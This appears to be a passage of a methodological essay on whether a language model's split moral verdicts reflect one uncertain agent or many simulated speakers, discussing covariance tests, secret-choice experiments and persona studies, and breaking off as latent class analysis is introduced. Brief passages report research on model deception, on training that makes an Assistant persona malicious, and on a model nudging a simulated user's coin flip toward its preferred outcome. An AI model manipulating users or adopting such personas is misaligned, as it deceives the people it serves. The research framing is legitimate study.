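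Not all of the switching reflects opinion. People who spent only about two seconds on a question switched about half the time, as they would if they answered at random, and the rate leveled off at about 22% for those who took ten seconds or more. Doubt can also go undetected, because people who follow the best-guess rule never switch. A panel of them would look like a firmly divided public even if every member was in doubt. Re-interviewing measures only how much a person's answers vary, so researchers need a linking rule to infer what the person believes.

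### One person with several preferences

Researchers who study choice have a similar dispute about the answers of a single person. Experimenters ask people to choose between two options, such as gambles, and often get a different choice when they repeat the pair. The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues model these choices as draws from a mixture of consistent preferences. Each preference ranks all the options, so one that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. If the person draws a new ranking for every choice, the choices can still form a cycle. For example, the person might choose A over B using the ranking A-B-C, B over C using B-C-A, and C over A using C-A-B.

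Researchers can test whether such a mixture could explain a person's choices even if they can't observe which ranking the person is using. Suppose that someone chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. At least 40% of the rankings drawn must then have A above B and B above C, so the person must choose A over C at least 40% of the time. If the person does so only 30% of the time, no mixture of consistent rankings can explain the choices. The test requires the same person to judge each pair many times, but it uses only the frequencies for each pair, not which answers occurred together. The usual statistical tests of whether a small violation is due to chance treat the repetitions as independent draws from an unchanging mixture.

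Another psychologist, Michael Birnbaum, tests that assumption of independence. A person might keep one ranking for a whole session and adopt another in the next. The overall frequencies could be the same as if the person drew a new ranking for every choice, but the answers within a session would be correlated. Suppose the experimenter asks about A and B twice in each session and A wins 70% of the time overall. If the person draws a new ranking each time, the two answers agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of sessions, whereas if the person keeps one ranking throughout each session, the answers always agree, apart from slips. Birnbaum's approach therefore requires a record of which answers came from which session, and enough sessions to compare.

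These two possibilities correspond to the fresh-draw and one-theory rules for an uncertain agent. The experimenter knows that one person gave all the answers, so if they do hang together, nobody infers that several people were present. For a language model, that inference would need a further argument. (Latent class models, which sort respondents into unobserved groups by their patterns of answers, raise the same difficulty.)

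### Nobody to re-interview

Lazarsfeld could only imagine questioning a person repeatedly with nothing carried over from one time to the next, but researchers can do this with a language model by starting a new conversation each time. The 700 approvals in the hostage case therefore seem to measure the model's probability of approving, just as repeated questioning would measure Mr Brown's.

But the interviewer in the story knows that Mr Brown gives every answer, even after his memory is wiped. In a real panel, the survey's records link each person's first answer to the second. A fresh sample from a model has no such link to an earlier one. The 1,000 samples are like copies of Mr Brown on the uncertain-agent account, and like 1,000 interviews with people picked at random from a crowd on the confident-speakers account.

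A researcher could nevertheless treat samples 1 and 2 as two interviews with one respondent, samples 3 and 4 as two interviews with another, and so on. If an uncertain agent draws a fresh verdict each time, 42% of the pairs should disagree (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). If confident speakers produce the verdicts, the figure is also 42%, because each sample draws a new speaker. People with such firm opinions in a human panel would give the same answer both times, but Converse's method would find no stable opinions in these pairs, even if every speaker was completely sure.

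A researcher can link a model's answers to one speaker by describing that speaker in the prompt. Jenke and King had Claude, Anthropic's language model, imitate 1,500 of their respondents, matched on characteristics such as age, education and party. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less often than the real ones. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually gave the same answer again when it answered as a particular person. These results show how consistent a simulated speaker is when the prompt specifies who it is. The hostage prompt doesn't describe a speaker, so the results don't show whether the answers to it come from speakers of this kind.

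Researchers could also ask the second question in the same conversation, where the first speaker, if there was one, may still be answering. But without the wiped memory, the model can read its first verdict and may repeat it for that reason alone.

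## When in a run could a language model settle on one speaker?

The confident-speakers account assumes that a speaker exists before giving a verdict. This is true of a human survey, where the respondents exist before anyone interviews them. A language model has no such respondents, and the way it generates text limits when a speaker could first exist.

### Before the first token

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a model produces each token, as part of a discussion of when researchers can fairly call a model deceptive. The text so far determines the model's internal state, the set of numbers it computes from that text. That state determines the probabilities for the next token, and only the sampling step, which picks the token, involves chance. Apart from small rounding differences between computers, the same model given the same text is always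 in the same state.

All 1,000 runs of the hostage question begin with the same prompt. Until the sampling step picks a first token, the model is in the same state in the 700 runs that will end in "permissible" as in the 300 that will end in "impermissible", so no run can have its own speaker yet.

Computers usually generate random numbers from a seed, which settles each run's outcome in advance, but the seed belongs to the sampling program and the model never receives it. Differences between prompts are a more serious exception. If a chat service adds something different to each conversation, such as the time or notes about the user, the runs can differ from the start.

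The argument rules out a separate speaker for each run, but the shared state could still represent many speakers at once. Kang and colleagues' formula draws a speaker and then an utterance, but a model can produce the same weighted average without drawing a speaker. Similarly, a pollster who knows that 70% of a town approves can make up a typical answer without calling anyone.

### One word or a paragraph

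If the prompt asks for a one-word verdict, the first random step in the run is sampling that verdict, so no speaker could have appeared earlier. Saying that an approving speaker produced the word "permissible" adds nothing to saying that the model sampled it, except perhaps a prediction about what the model would write next.

An answer that begins with reasoning gives the model more points at which it could settle on one speaker. In the earlier example, answers opened either with the hostages' lives or with the wrongness of killing. If every speaker is confident and 70% of them approve, the opening changes which speakers could be writing.

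| Text so far | Share of runs | Probability that the speaker approves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 100% | 0.70 |
| Opens with the hostages' lives | 60% | 1.00 |
| Opens with the wrongness of killing | 40% | 0.25 |

If the opening puts the hostages' lives first, it has settled the speaker's opinion. Otherwise, both kinds of speaker remain possible until a later token rules one out.

An uncertain agent could produce the same table. Its credence would start at 0.7, rise to 1 if the hostages happened to come up first, and fall to 0.25 if the killing did. Zaller and Feldman's survey respondents behaved much like this, giving answers that depended on which reasons came to mind. Finding the sentence that decides a verdict therefore doesn't show whether that sentence selected a speaker or changed one agent's mind.

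*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures when a model's answer becomes settled. The researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, work out whether the sum of four numbers was even and give its verdict at the end of a five-line response. After each token, they calculated the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. On average, the eventual verdict took a lasting lead, with a probability of at least 88%, 17 to 20 tokens before it appeared. When the model compared two sums instead, the lead came 31 tokens before the verdict, which came only about 37 tokens into the response.

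These tests always took the model's most probable token, so the prompt alone determined every answer. The timings show when the model's probabilities came to favor that answer. Measuring randomly sampled moral answers the same way would be more useful here, because it could locate the token at which two runs of the same dilemma diverge.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, used random sampling on a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. Driving is the only sensible answer, since the car has to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. In 22 runs, Jo examined the model's state shortly before the recommendation, using a second model trained to answer questions about such states. The second model output "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that went on to recommend walking and in 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving.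 On unrelated text, it output "walk" only 17% of the time. Six runs are too few to support much, but the result looks more like a leaning toward walking in all runs, which late tokens occasionally overrode, than like a mix of runs already settled on walking and runs already settled on driving.

Jo also cites research that predicted a model's final answer quite accurately from its state before it had written any reasoning. This is consistent with the shared-state argument, because such predictions rely on the model leaning different ways on different questions. All runs of one question share the same starting state, so the prediction cannot distinguish between them. In the hostage case it would be the same all 1,000 times, and therefore right at most 700 times.

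*Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied how models answer when two documents in the prompt contradict each other. A Qwen model's state while it was forming its answer predicted almost perfectly which document it would follow, scoring 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its state at the end of the prompt was a much weaker predictor.

### Simulators and roles

The idea that language models simulate speakers owes much to "Simulators", a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus. The essay compares a model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text, called simulacra, to the things that exist under those laws. The model alone doesn't determine which character appears, because that also depends on the prompt and on which tokens happen to be sampled. On this view, the 1,000 hostage runs can contain many characters, and one character's verdict tells us little about what the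 others would say. But the characters exist only through text, so a one-word answer contains very little of any character.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, mainly for models without assistant training. In the simpler of their two metaphors, the model plays a single character. In the other, it maintains a "superposition" of characters that fit the conversation so far. The word comes from quantum physics, but here it means only a probability distribution over the characters, which narrows as the conversation continues. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer rather than a scripted actor, who would have studied one role in advance.

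Their illustration is the game of Twenty Questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. This could not happen if it had picked an object at the start and kept to it. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game and compares it to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's version, in which nobody chooses an object beforehand and the answers gradually create one.

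The same test works on a moral answer. A researcher could keep the first sentence of one reply to the hostage question and have the model complete the reply 100 times. That sentence was enough to settle the verdict if all 100 completions end in "permissible", but not if they divide 70/30. Repeating this after each sentence would show where in the reply the verdict became fixed.

The role-play view supports neither account of split moral verdicts as first stated. On this view, a model does not pick one speaker in advance, and it has no beliefs of its own, so there is no single doubter behind the characters. Shanahan and colleagues avoid claiming that a model explicitly represents its possible characters. The superposition of characters may be only a convenient description of what the model could go on to write.

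### Versions of one Assistant

Commercial chatbots have had further training, and Marks and colleagues describe its effect in Bayesian terms. In their persona selection model, a pretrained model has a probability distribution over characters, and each training example is evidence about which kind of character the Assistant is. For instance, training on wrong answers to medical questions makes it more probable that the Assistant is malicious or sarcastic. After training, the model still has a distribution, now over versions of the Assistant. Context and chance affect which version appears in a given run.

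So one named character answers the moral question, but that character may not have one settled opinion. Under the persona selection model, the language model might give 70% of the weight to versions of the Assistant that approve of the killing and 30% to versions that object, or it might give nearly all the weight to a single version that is unsure.

Marks and colleagues also consider whether training might produce a simple mechanism that selects a persona to serve some goal, such as keeping users engaged. The timing problem would still apply. All 1,000 runs start from the same prompt, so the mechanism would select the same persona in each until the sampled tokens began to differ.

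One of their observations bears on how separate the speakers could be. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant a task the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the pretrained version usually gave each outcome about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's words. If moral opinions spread between characters in the same way, an assistant's simulated speakers may not be as independent as people in a crowd.

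In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to combine two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who knows arithmetic and one who answers "No" to apparent trick questions. Whatever the cause, reasoning that seems to settle on a point of view doesn't always determine the words that follow.

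### Can a model keep a secret choice?

Someone who thinks a model settles on a speaker early might reply that it could choose a viewpoint silently and reveal it later. Several recent experiments test for silent choices of numbers and words, which are easier to check than moral outlooks.

Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every conversation then contained the same text, so by the shared-state argument no conversation could contain its own choice. When Shkolnikov asked which option they had chosen, the answers ranged across all ten. When the prompt instead assigned a secret choice, such as number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In a third version, Shkolnikov let the sampling step pick an option and left it in the conversation, and the models stuck to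 it in about 99% of cases.

Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" to name the mistake of reading a later report as proof of an earlier choice. The same mistake is possible with reasons. After the models named an option, their explanations fitted it, even though the explanations could not have caused the choice. If a model outputs a verdict and then a claim that it has always judged acts by their outcomes, that claim is poor evidence that a speaker with that view existed before the verdict.

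An earlier test by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, relies on the fact that if someone has picked a number from 1 to 10, the probabilities for the ten numbers must add up to 1. The researchers asked 17 models to think of a number and then, in separate conversations, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. For 11 of the models, the shares of "yes" answers added up to 0.05 or less, because the models nearly always denied having picked the number they were asked about.

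When the range was 1 to 10, one version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the correct total of 1, and said "yes" to seven about 60% of the time. But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the match at 10 looks like an accident. Even a perfect total wouldn't prove that the model had picked a number, because every conversation had the same text before the question, and a model can give probabilities that add up to 1 without choosing a number.

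Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on a longer game, in which it had to compare a secret object with others by size, weight and similar properties. In 13.5% of games, it answered 250 questions without contradicting itself. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told the model the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still succeeded in only 27.5% of games. Many of the failures must therefore have come from making the comparisons.

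Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or things and answer questions about it. After each turn, they asked a copy of the conversation which item the model had selected, so the question wouldn't affect the main game. GPT-4o's reported choice changed at least once in every game, and in about 43% of turns when the items were numbers and 23% when they were things. The researchers concluded that the model's internal belief drifted. Shkolnikov offers a simpler explanation: the model never made a choice, and each copy reported whatever the model favored after the latest questions. In Shkolnikov's own tests, similar drift appeared when the models had only been told to choose, and it almost vanished when the prompt contained a choice.

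Steadier reports would not show that a model had picked a number. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to keep its reported probabilities close to those in its first report, and the rate of change fell from 37% to 14% of turns. But a model that strongly favors seven will also report seven every time in every game, even if it never picked it.

### Why the speaker has to be in the text

A theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this limitation. In Hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the game so far fits two words, and the next guess is a letter that only one of them contains. Whether the first player should accept the letter depends on which word they chose. A model that works only from the visible conversation has the same probability of accepting it either way, so it can't be sure to match an earlier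 choice unless the conversation reveals that choice.

Baldelli and colleagues tested this by copying each game after four turns. They asked one copy for the secret word and asked other copies about five words that fitted the game, including the one the first copy had revealed. A model passed if it confirmed only that word. Four open models passed between 2% and 12% of the time. Standard chat interfaces normally discard a model's private reasoning after each turn. When the researchers kept it, the rates rose to between 82% and 98%. A short private note, updated every turn by a fixed procedure, did about as well for three of the four models. So a model can keep to a secret choice if it writes the choice down where it can read it later.

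A moral theory can take the place of the secret word. Suppose a model's first verdict is one that both an outcome-based theory and a theory of strict prohibitions would give. If the theories disagree about the next dilemma, a model that sees only the first verdict has no record of which theory it was supposed to be following. This is a problem both for confident speakers and for an uncertain agent that follows the one-theory rule, which requires it to draw a theory at the start and keep it. In both cases, the text has to show which theory is in use. Hidden reasoning about the first dilemma would help only if the model could still read it when it reached the second.

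The model can still answer as if a speaker had been present from the start. If it permits killing the gang leader with probability 0.7 and then always gives the same verdict on torture, it will permit both acts in 70% of samples and neither in 30%. Drawing a speaker before the first question would give the same figures. Either process can produce any pattern of answers, because the probability of a whole sequence is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The experiments on secret choices are therefore evidence against a speaker who exists early, but not against the pattern of answers such a speaker would give.

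### The versions that remain

The confident-speakers account fails in the version most like an opinion poll, where each run has a different respondent behind it from the beginning. Two other versions are still possible.

In one version, the first few sampled tokens fix a speaker. This version suits answers that begin with reasoning, and researchers can partly test it by having the model complete the same partial answer many times. Nearly all the completions should reach the same verdict, even when the partial answer stops well before the model states one. However, an uncertain agent whose early thoughts decide its answer would produce the same result. The version also can't explain split one-word verdicts, which have no earlier sampled tokens to fix a speaker.

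In the other, the model represents a weighted set of speakers before any token, and the set is the same in all 1,000 runs. This covers one-word verdicts, but it also brings the account much closer to its rival, because a single state produces every sample, as it would in an uncertain agent. A weight of 0.7 on approving speakers and a credence of 0.7 give the same probability of "permissible", and telling them apart might require measurements inside the model. The speaker account makes a further prediction only if each speaker also has opinions on other questions, so that one sampled verdict changes the probabilities of the next.

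## What do answers to related dilemmas in the same conversation add?

If each conversation has its own speaker, that speaker's verdicts on related dilemmas should fit together. A researcher could check this by asking both earlier questions, about killing the gang's leader and torturing a captured gang member, in each of 1,000 new conversations. Suppose each act gets "permissible" in 70% of them.

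### The two-dilemma case

If every speaker is sure and always judges the two acts alike, the pairs occur in these proportions:

| Consistent, confident speakers | Torture permissible | Torture impermissible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing permissible | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Killing impermissible | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An uncertain agent that draws a new verdict for each question gives the same totals, but it permits both acts in only 49% of conversations and permits just one in 42%. However, an uncertain agent that follows the one-theory rule produces exactly the table above. The pairs of answers can therefore show whether something settles both verdicts together, but not whether it is a confident speaker or a theory that an uncertain agent has drawn.

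Covariance summarizes the pairs of yes/no answers in one number, which is the share of conversations that permit both acts minus the share expected if the answers were unrelated. It is 0.70 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the table and 0.49 − 0.49 = 0 for the agent that draws each answer afresh. With two 70/30 splits, the covariance can range from −0.09, when no conversation forbids both acts, to 0.21.

### What the covariance measures

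Suppose a speaker approves of the killing with probability a and of the torture with probability b. Local independence is the assumption that, for a given speaker, one answer carries no information about the other. That speaker then permits both acts with probability a × b. Averaging over speakers, weighted by how often each appears, gives

share permitting both = average of ab

The shares permitting each act are the average of a and the average of b, so

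covariance of the verdicts = average of ab − (average of a) × (average of b)

The right-hand side is the covariance of a and b across speakers. If all 1,000 conversations have the same speaker, a and b never vary and the covariance is zero, however undecided that speaker is.

Answers to one question cannot separate differences between speakers from the speakers' own indecision, because both contribute to the variance of a single verdict. Under local independence, indecision adds nothing to the covariance between two verdicts, so the four ways of reaching 70% that fitted the hostage data equally well can now be distinguished. The table assumes that each speaker approves of both acts with the same probability.

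| Who gives the verdicts | Covariance | Both permissible | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always approve, 30% never do | 0.21 | 70% | 0% |
| 40% always approve, 40% approve with probability 0.6, 20% with probability 0.3 | 0.072 | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 10% always approve, 90% approve with probability 2/3 | 0.01 | 50% | 40% |
| One agent draws afresh with probability 0.7 | 0 | 49% | 42% |

The last column repeats the switching rates of a human panel, because the second dilemma serves as a second interview. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error of a covariance near zero is about 0.007. That is enough to tell the second row from the last but not the third, which would take about 10,000 conversations.

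Even if speakers don't approve of both acts equally, the covariance sets a minimum for how much speakers differ from one another, because it can't exceed the square root of the product of the variances of a and b. Each split has a variance of 0.21, so a covariance of 0.10 would mean that differences between speakers account for at least 48% of the two splits on average.

A covariance of zero is harder to interpret, because confident speakers could have unrelated opinions about killing and torture. Their answers would then have the same zero covariance as those of an uncertain agent that draws each answer afresh. A zero is therefore evidence only against confident speakers whose opinions on these dilemmas are correlated.

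Very similar dilemmas would make that prediction stronger, since anyone with a firm opinion should answer two near-copies alike. But the model can read its first verdict when it gives the second, and the more similar the questions are, the more reason it has to repeat that verdict. Any influence of the first verdict on the second breaks local independence, can create covariance even without a speaker, and is hard to remove.

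### Building a battery

A useful battery needs dilemmas on which moral theories predict different patterns of verdicts. The small example below uses simplified theories, the third of which permits harming people only if they consent.

| Question | Best outcome | Strict prohibitions | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| May someone kill the gang's leader to save the hostages? | Yes | No | No |
| May someone torture a gang member to find them? | Yes | No | No |
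| May someone refuse to kill one person if five others will then die? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May a doctor end the life of a dying patient who asks for it? | Yes | No | Yes |

The third question helps avoid mistaking a general tendency to answer "permissible" for the use of different moral theories. If a model gave that answer more freely in some conversations than in others, the covariance between every pair of questions would be positive. Under the theories, the covariance between the first and third questions is negative. It is −0.21 if 70% of conversations follow the first theory, 20% the second and 10% the third.

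Four yes/no questions have 16 possible answer patterns, and these theories allow only three of them. An agent that drew every verdict afresh, with the same frequency of "permissible" on each question, would land on one of the three in about 30% of conversations. A model that followed one theory per conversation would do so every time. (Fitting unobserved groups to such patterns needs further assumptions, which belong to latent class analysis.)

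The researcher would put the whole battery into one conversation and repeat it at least 1,000 times, shuffling the order of the dilemmas. If the torture question always followed the killing question, that order could affect its answers. The researcher should also reverse the wording in some conversations by asking whether the act is forbidden. A speaker with an opinion should then switch from "yes" to "no", while a model that merely favors the word "yes" should not.

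These variations can create covariance of their own. Suppose one wording gets 90% approval on both dilemmas and another gets 50%, with each verdict drawn independently. If the two wordings are equally common, each dilemma gets 70% approval overall, but the pooled answers have a covariance of 0.04. The formula applies to wordings as well as speakers. The researcher should therefore calculate the covariance separately for each version of the prompt, or at least subtract the part explained by known differences between versions.

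The battery also needs a control in which each dilemma has its own conversation. Pairing these answers at random within the same wording makes their expected correlation zero. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that most earlier survey simulations asked each question separately, so among simulated respondents with the same description, no answer could depend on another. The control also provides a baseline for each verdict. If the model approves of the killing 70% of the time when asked about it alone, but 85% of the time after the torture question, the earlier text has affected the verdict.

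### A questionnaire about values

Psychologists have long used correlations of this kind to study people. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports such correlations for a 30-item questionnaire about five moral concerns. Scores for care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and scores for loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups were only 0.08 to 0.37, a pattern that average scores could not reveal.

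Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, looked for a similar structure in language models' answers. They used a questionnaire about 19 values, such as security, independence and care for others, with three items for each. Each of the 57 items describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves on a scale from 1 to 6. In human data, the values form a circle. People who rate one value highly also tend to rate its neighbors highly and values on the opposite side lower.

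The researchers gave all 57 items to a model in one session and ran 300 sessions with each kind of prompt. They tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. For each set of sessions, they calculated the correlations between the 19 values and mapped the values so that strongly correlated ones were close together. They then rotated and shifted this map to fit, as closely as possible, a human map based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The score was the squared distance that remained between the two maps, so a lower score means a closer match.

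The basic prompt, which contained only the questionnaire and its instructions, produced mismatches from 0.44 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.88 for GPT-4 at temperature 0.7. The mismatches fell to between 0.10 and 0.22 when the prompt also told the model to answer as a person with a certain value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Adding names, demographic details or short invented biographies gave mixed results, usually worse than those from naming a value.

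Rozen and colleagues concluded that the basic prompt does not produce a population of human-like personas. Its sessions either hardly differed or contained conflicting answers to items about the same value. If the sessions hardly differ, there is no split that a crowd of speakers could explain. Conflicting answers are evidence against speakers with firm values, unless those values are unlike human ones. The mismatch score can't rule out such speakers because it measures resemblance to the human map, so a model whose answers correlate strongly with one another could still score badly.

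Another problem is that any correlations at temperature 0 would come almost entirely from a change of pronouns. Half the sessions used a version of the questionnaire about men and half used one about women. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable token, so it can produce only two different sets of answers to the basic prompt, apart from small computing differences.

The named-value prompt succeeded because the researchers named different values in different sessions. The models gave high scores to values neighboring the named one and low scores to distant ones, so the covariance came from differences in the prompt. This shows that a model can keep to an outlook through 57 answers when the prompt supplies it. The confident-speakers account requires this ability, but the result doesn't show that the model adopts different outlooks when the prompt is always the same.

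The researchers also tried asking the Llama models one item at a time. A named value still gave the best match, and neither format was consistently better. They did not compare correlations under the two formats for the basic prompt, where the effect of the format would have been most informative for this question.

### Does a simulated crowd contain the right people?

The models in that study are now old, but Kumagae and Kaneko tested six newer ones in September and October 2026, ranging from small open models to inexpensive commercial ones. They took 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. In the prompts, they described respondents by up to eight attributes, such as age, sex and income, and they generated 100 respondents for each combination.

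They wanted to know whether the simulated respondents resembled real ones in all their answers at once, and their measure works as follows:

1. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers, from 0 if they agree on everything to 1 if they differ as much as possible on every question.
2. For each real respondent, the researchers find the nearest simulated one.
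3. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how badly the simulation misses the people it covers least well.
4. They divide the result by the same figure for real respondents and their nearest real neighbors.

A score of 1 means the simulation covers the public as well as another sample of real people would, and higher scores are worse. As a check, the researchers replaced the simulated respondents with a second group of real ones, and the score was 1.00 on both surveys.

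They also built artificial respondents without a language model. One method drew each answer independently from the real answer frequencies. Another, a Gaussian copula, kept those frequencies and imitated the correlations between answers to pairs of questions.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with answer frequencies corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
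| Independent draws from human frequencies | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Every model did worse than answers drawn independently of one another, which don't represent consistent people. The comparison favors the artificial respondents because the researchers fitted them to the same people they had to match. But fitting the copula to a separate sample raised its score only to 1.09 on the World Values Survey (lower is better), still well below the models' scores.

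The second row of the table matters most for split verdicts. The researchers changed some of the simulated answers until each answer was as common as it was among humans. The models then had roughly the same marginal distributions as the independent draws, but all six scored slightly better than those draws. The most likely reason is that the models' answers were correlated in some of the ways human answers are, though less so than the copula's.

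The models also failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B produced respondents who resembled typical people and missed unusual ones. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano tended to produce respondents unlike anyone in the human sample. Measuring only how well the models covered the public would not reveal this difference.

### What helped

In the main tests, the model answered each question in a separate call. The prompt contained the respondent's description and up to three of that respondent's earlier answers. A simulated speaker can carry over from one call to the next only through text the model can read, so by the hundredth question most of a respondent's earlier answers could no longer guide the model.

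Including all the earlier answers in the prompt improved the score for all six models on both surveys. On a smaller set of groups, Gemma-4-12B's score fell from 1.21 to 1.11 on the World Values Survey, better than the 1.16 for independent draws. Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 1.27 to 1.16 on the election survey, where independent draws scored 1.27. The improvement fits equally well with a speaker who becomes more definite as the text grows and with a model that makes each answer agree with the earlier ones in the prompt.

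Moving GPT-5.4-nano from no reasoning to a low reasoning setting also improved its score, by 0.11 on the election survey and about 0.05 on the World Values Survey. The larger GPT-5.4 did better than nano on both surveys. Google's larger model did better than its smaller one on the election survey but slightly worse on the World Values Survey. Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 made almost no difference. None of these changes brought any model down to the copula's score.

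One group in the study comes close to an unprompted model because its description included only the survey year and US residence. All six models still did worse than independent draws for this group on the World Values Survey. On the election survey, the gap was consistent only for groups described by one to six attributes. Even the barest prompt included an instruction to answer as some person, whereas on the confident-speakers account the model simulates people without being instructed to.

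A poor score doesn't refute that account, since speakers inside a model need not resemble Americans. More generally, the study shows that researchers must look at answers from the same respondent. Kumagae and Kaneko examined an earlier measure that averages the answers within each demographic group and then correlates those averages across groups. Independent draws scored 0.994 on it for the World Values Survey, against 0.995 for real data. Shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group would leave the score unchanged, even though it would break up each person's combination of answers. Similarly, answers to two moral questions can be highly correlated across different prompts even when they are uncorrelated within a conversation.

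### Consistency without speakers

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) is the largest study covered here of whether models have consistent values. It used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared a model's answers to related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Large models were at least as consistent as human participants. Models trained further after pretraining were less consistent on topics such as euthanasia than on women's rights.

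But the measure compares the model's answer probabilities for separate questions. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on both euthanasia questions counts as perfectly consistent. In the two-dilemma case, consistent speakers and an agent that draws afresh would both get this score, although 42% of the agent's conversations contain one verdict of each kind. Human participants gave definite answers, so someone who said "yes" to one question and "no" to the other counted as inconsistent. A model can therefore do well on this measure without any of its simulated speakers being consistent.

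Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that small open models favored in short and long answers. For short answers, they had the models choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas and inferred which values the choices favored. For long answers, they had the models list arguments in order of importance and treated earlier arguments as signs of preferred values. The two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated, so a model's one-word verdicts might suggest different values from its essays.

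They also sampled ten long responses at temperature 0.9 and compared the resulting preferences, which were more stable after assistant training than before. But each set of preferences pooled responses to many dilemmas, so the averages could be stable even if different responses came from different speakers.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) comes closer to the moral case because it analyzes several ratings from the same response. People and five models read about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it, then rated the doctor's moral character and possible motives. People who suspected the doctor of wanting to harm a colleague gave lower character ratings. This link was weaker or absent in most of the models, even though they ranked the doctor's choices much as people did.

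It is unclear what these relations between ratings show about speakers. Many model ratings were at the top of the scale, which can weaken a correlation. All the ratings also concerned one story. The prompts gave each simulated respondent an age, gender and student status, though these made little difference to the ratings.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Most studies of joint answers assign a persona in the prompt. In Doudkin (2026), *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, 500 simulated respondents shared only 57 to 120 distinct persona descriptions, and repeated answers to the same description were nearly identical. Almost all the variety in such a panel comes from the descriptions, and the hostage prompt doesn't include one.

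Researchers have given models moral questionnaires without personas, but usually for purposes that don't require counting which moral answers occur together when the prompt stays the same. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how stable a model's ratings are and how much personas change them. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) uses answers without a persona as a baseline to compare with answers given under personas.

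*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Abdurahman and colleagues as finding little variance in models' answers and only weak versions of the expected relations between traits. If so, a count of speakers with distinct and coherent outlooks might find few in those models. But low variance also makes relations between traits harder to detect, so the two findings are not independent evidence against the presence of many speakers.

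No published study seems to have given one model the same set of moral dilemmas many times, with no persona and all the dilemmas in one conversation, and reported the joint distribution of its verdicts. Rozen and colleagues' study comes closest with its basic prompt, but it tested older models on general values.

If a model always gives the same verdict on a dilemma, that verdict can't covary with its answers to other dilemmas. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict on pushing a man onto train tracks to save five people in all 982 responses, even when the prompts varied the respondent's demographic details. Researchers would therefore first have to test many dilemmas separately and keep those with split verdicts. Pretrained models are the natural place to start because assistant training tends to make answers more uniform.

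## What can latent class analysis recover, and what must it assume?

Covariances summarize verdicts two at a time, whereas latent class analysis uses the whole pattern of answers in each conversation to infer the groups that might have produced it. Social scientists use the method to sort survey respondents into types when nobody's type is known. Applied to a language model, the method treats each conversation as a respondent and each class as a possible speaker.

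### The model

Suppose every conversation includes the questions about killing the gang's leader and torturing a gang member, plus a third about kidnapping the leader's brother to trade for the hostages. The three yes/no verdicts can form eight patterns.

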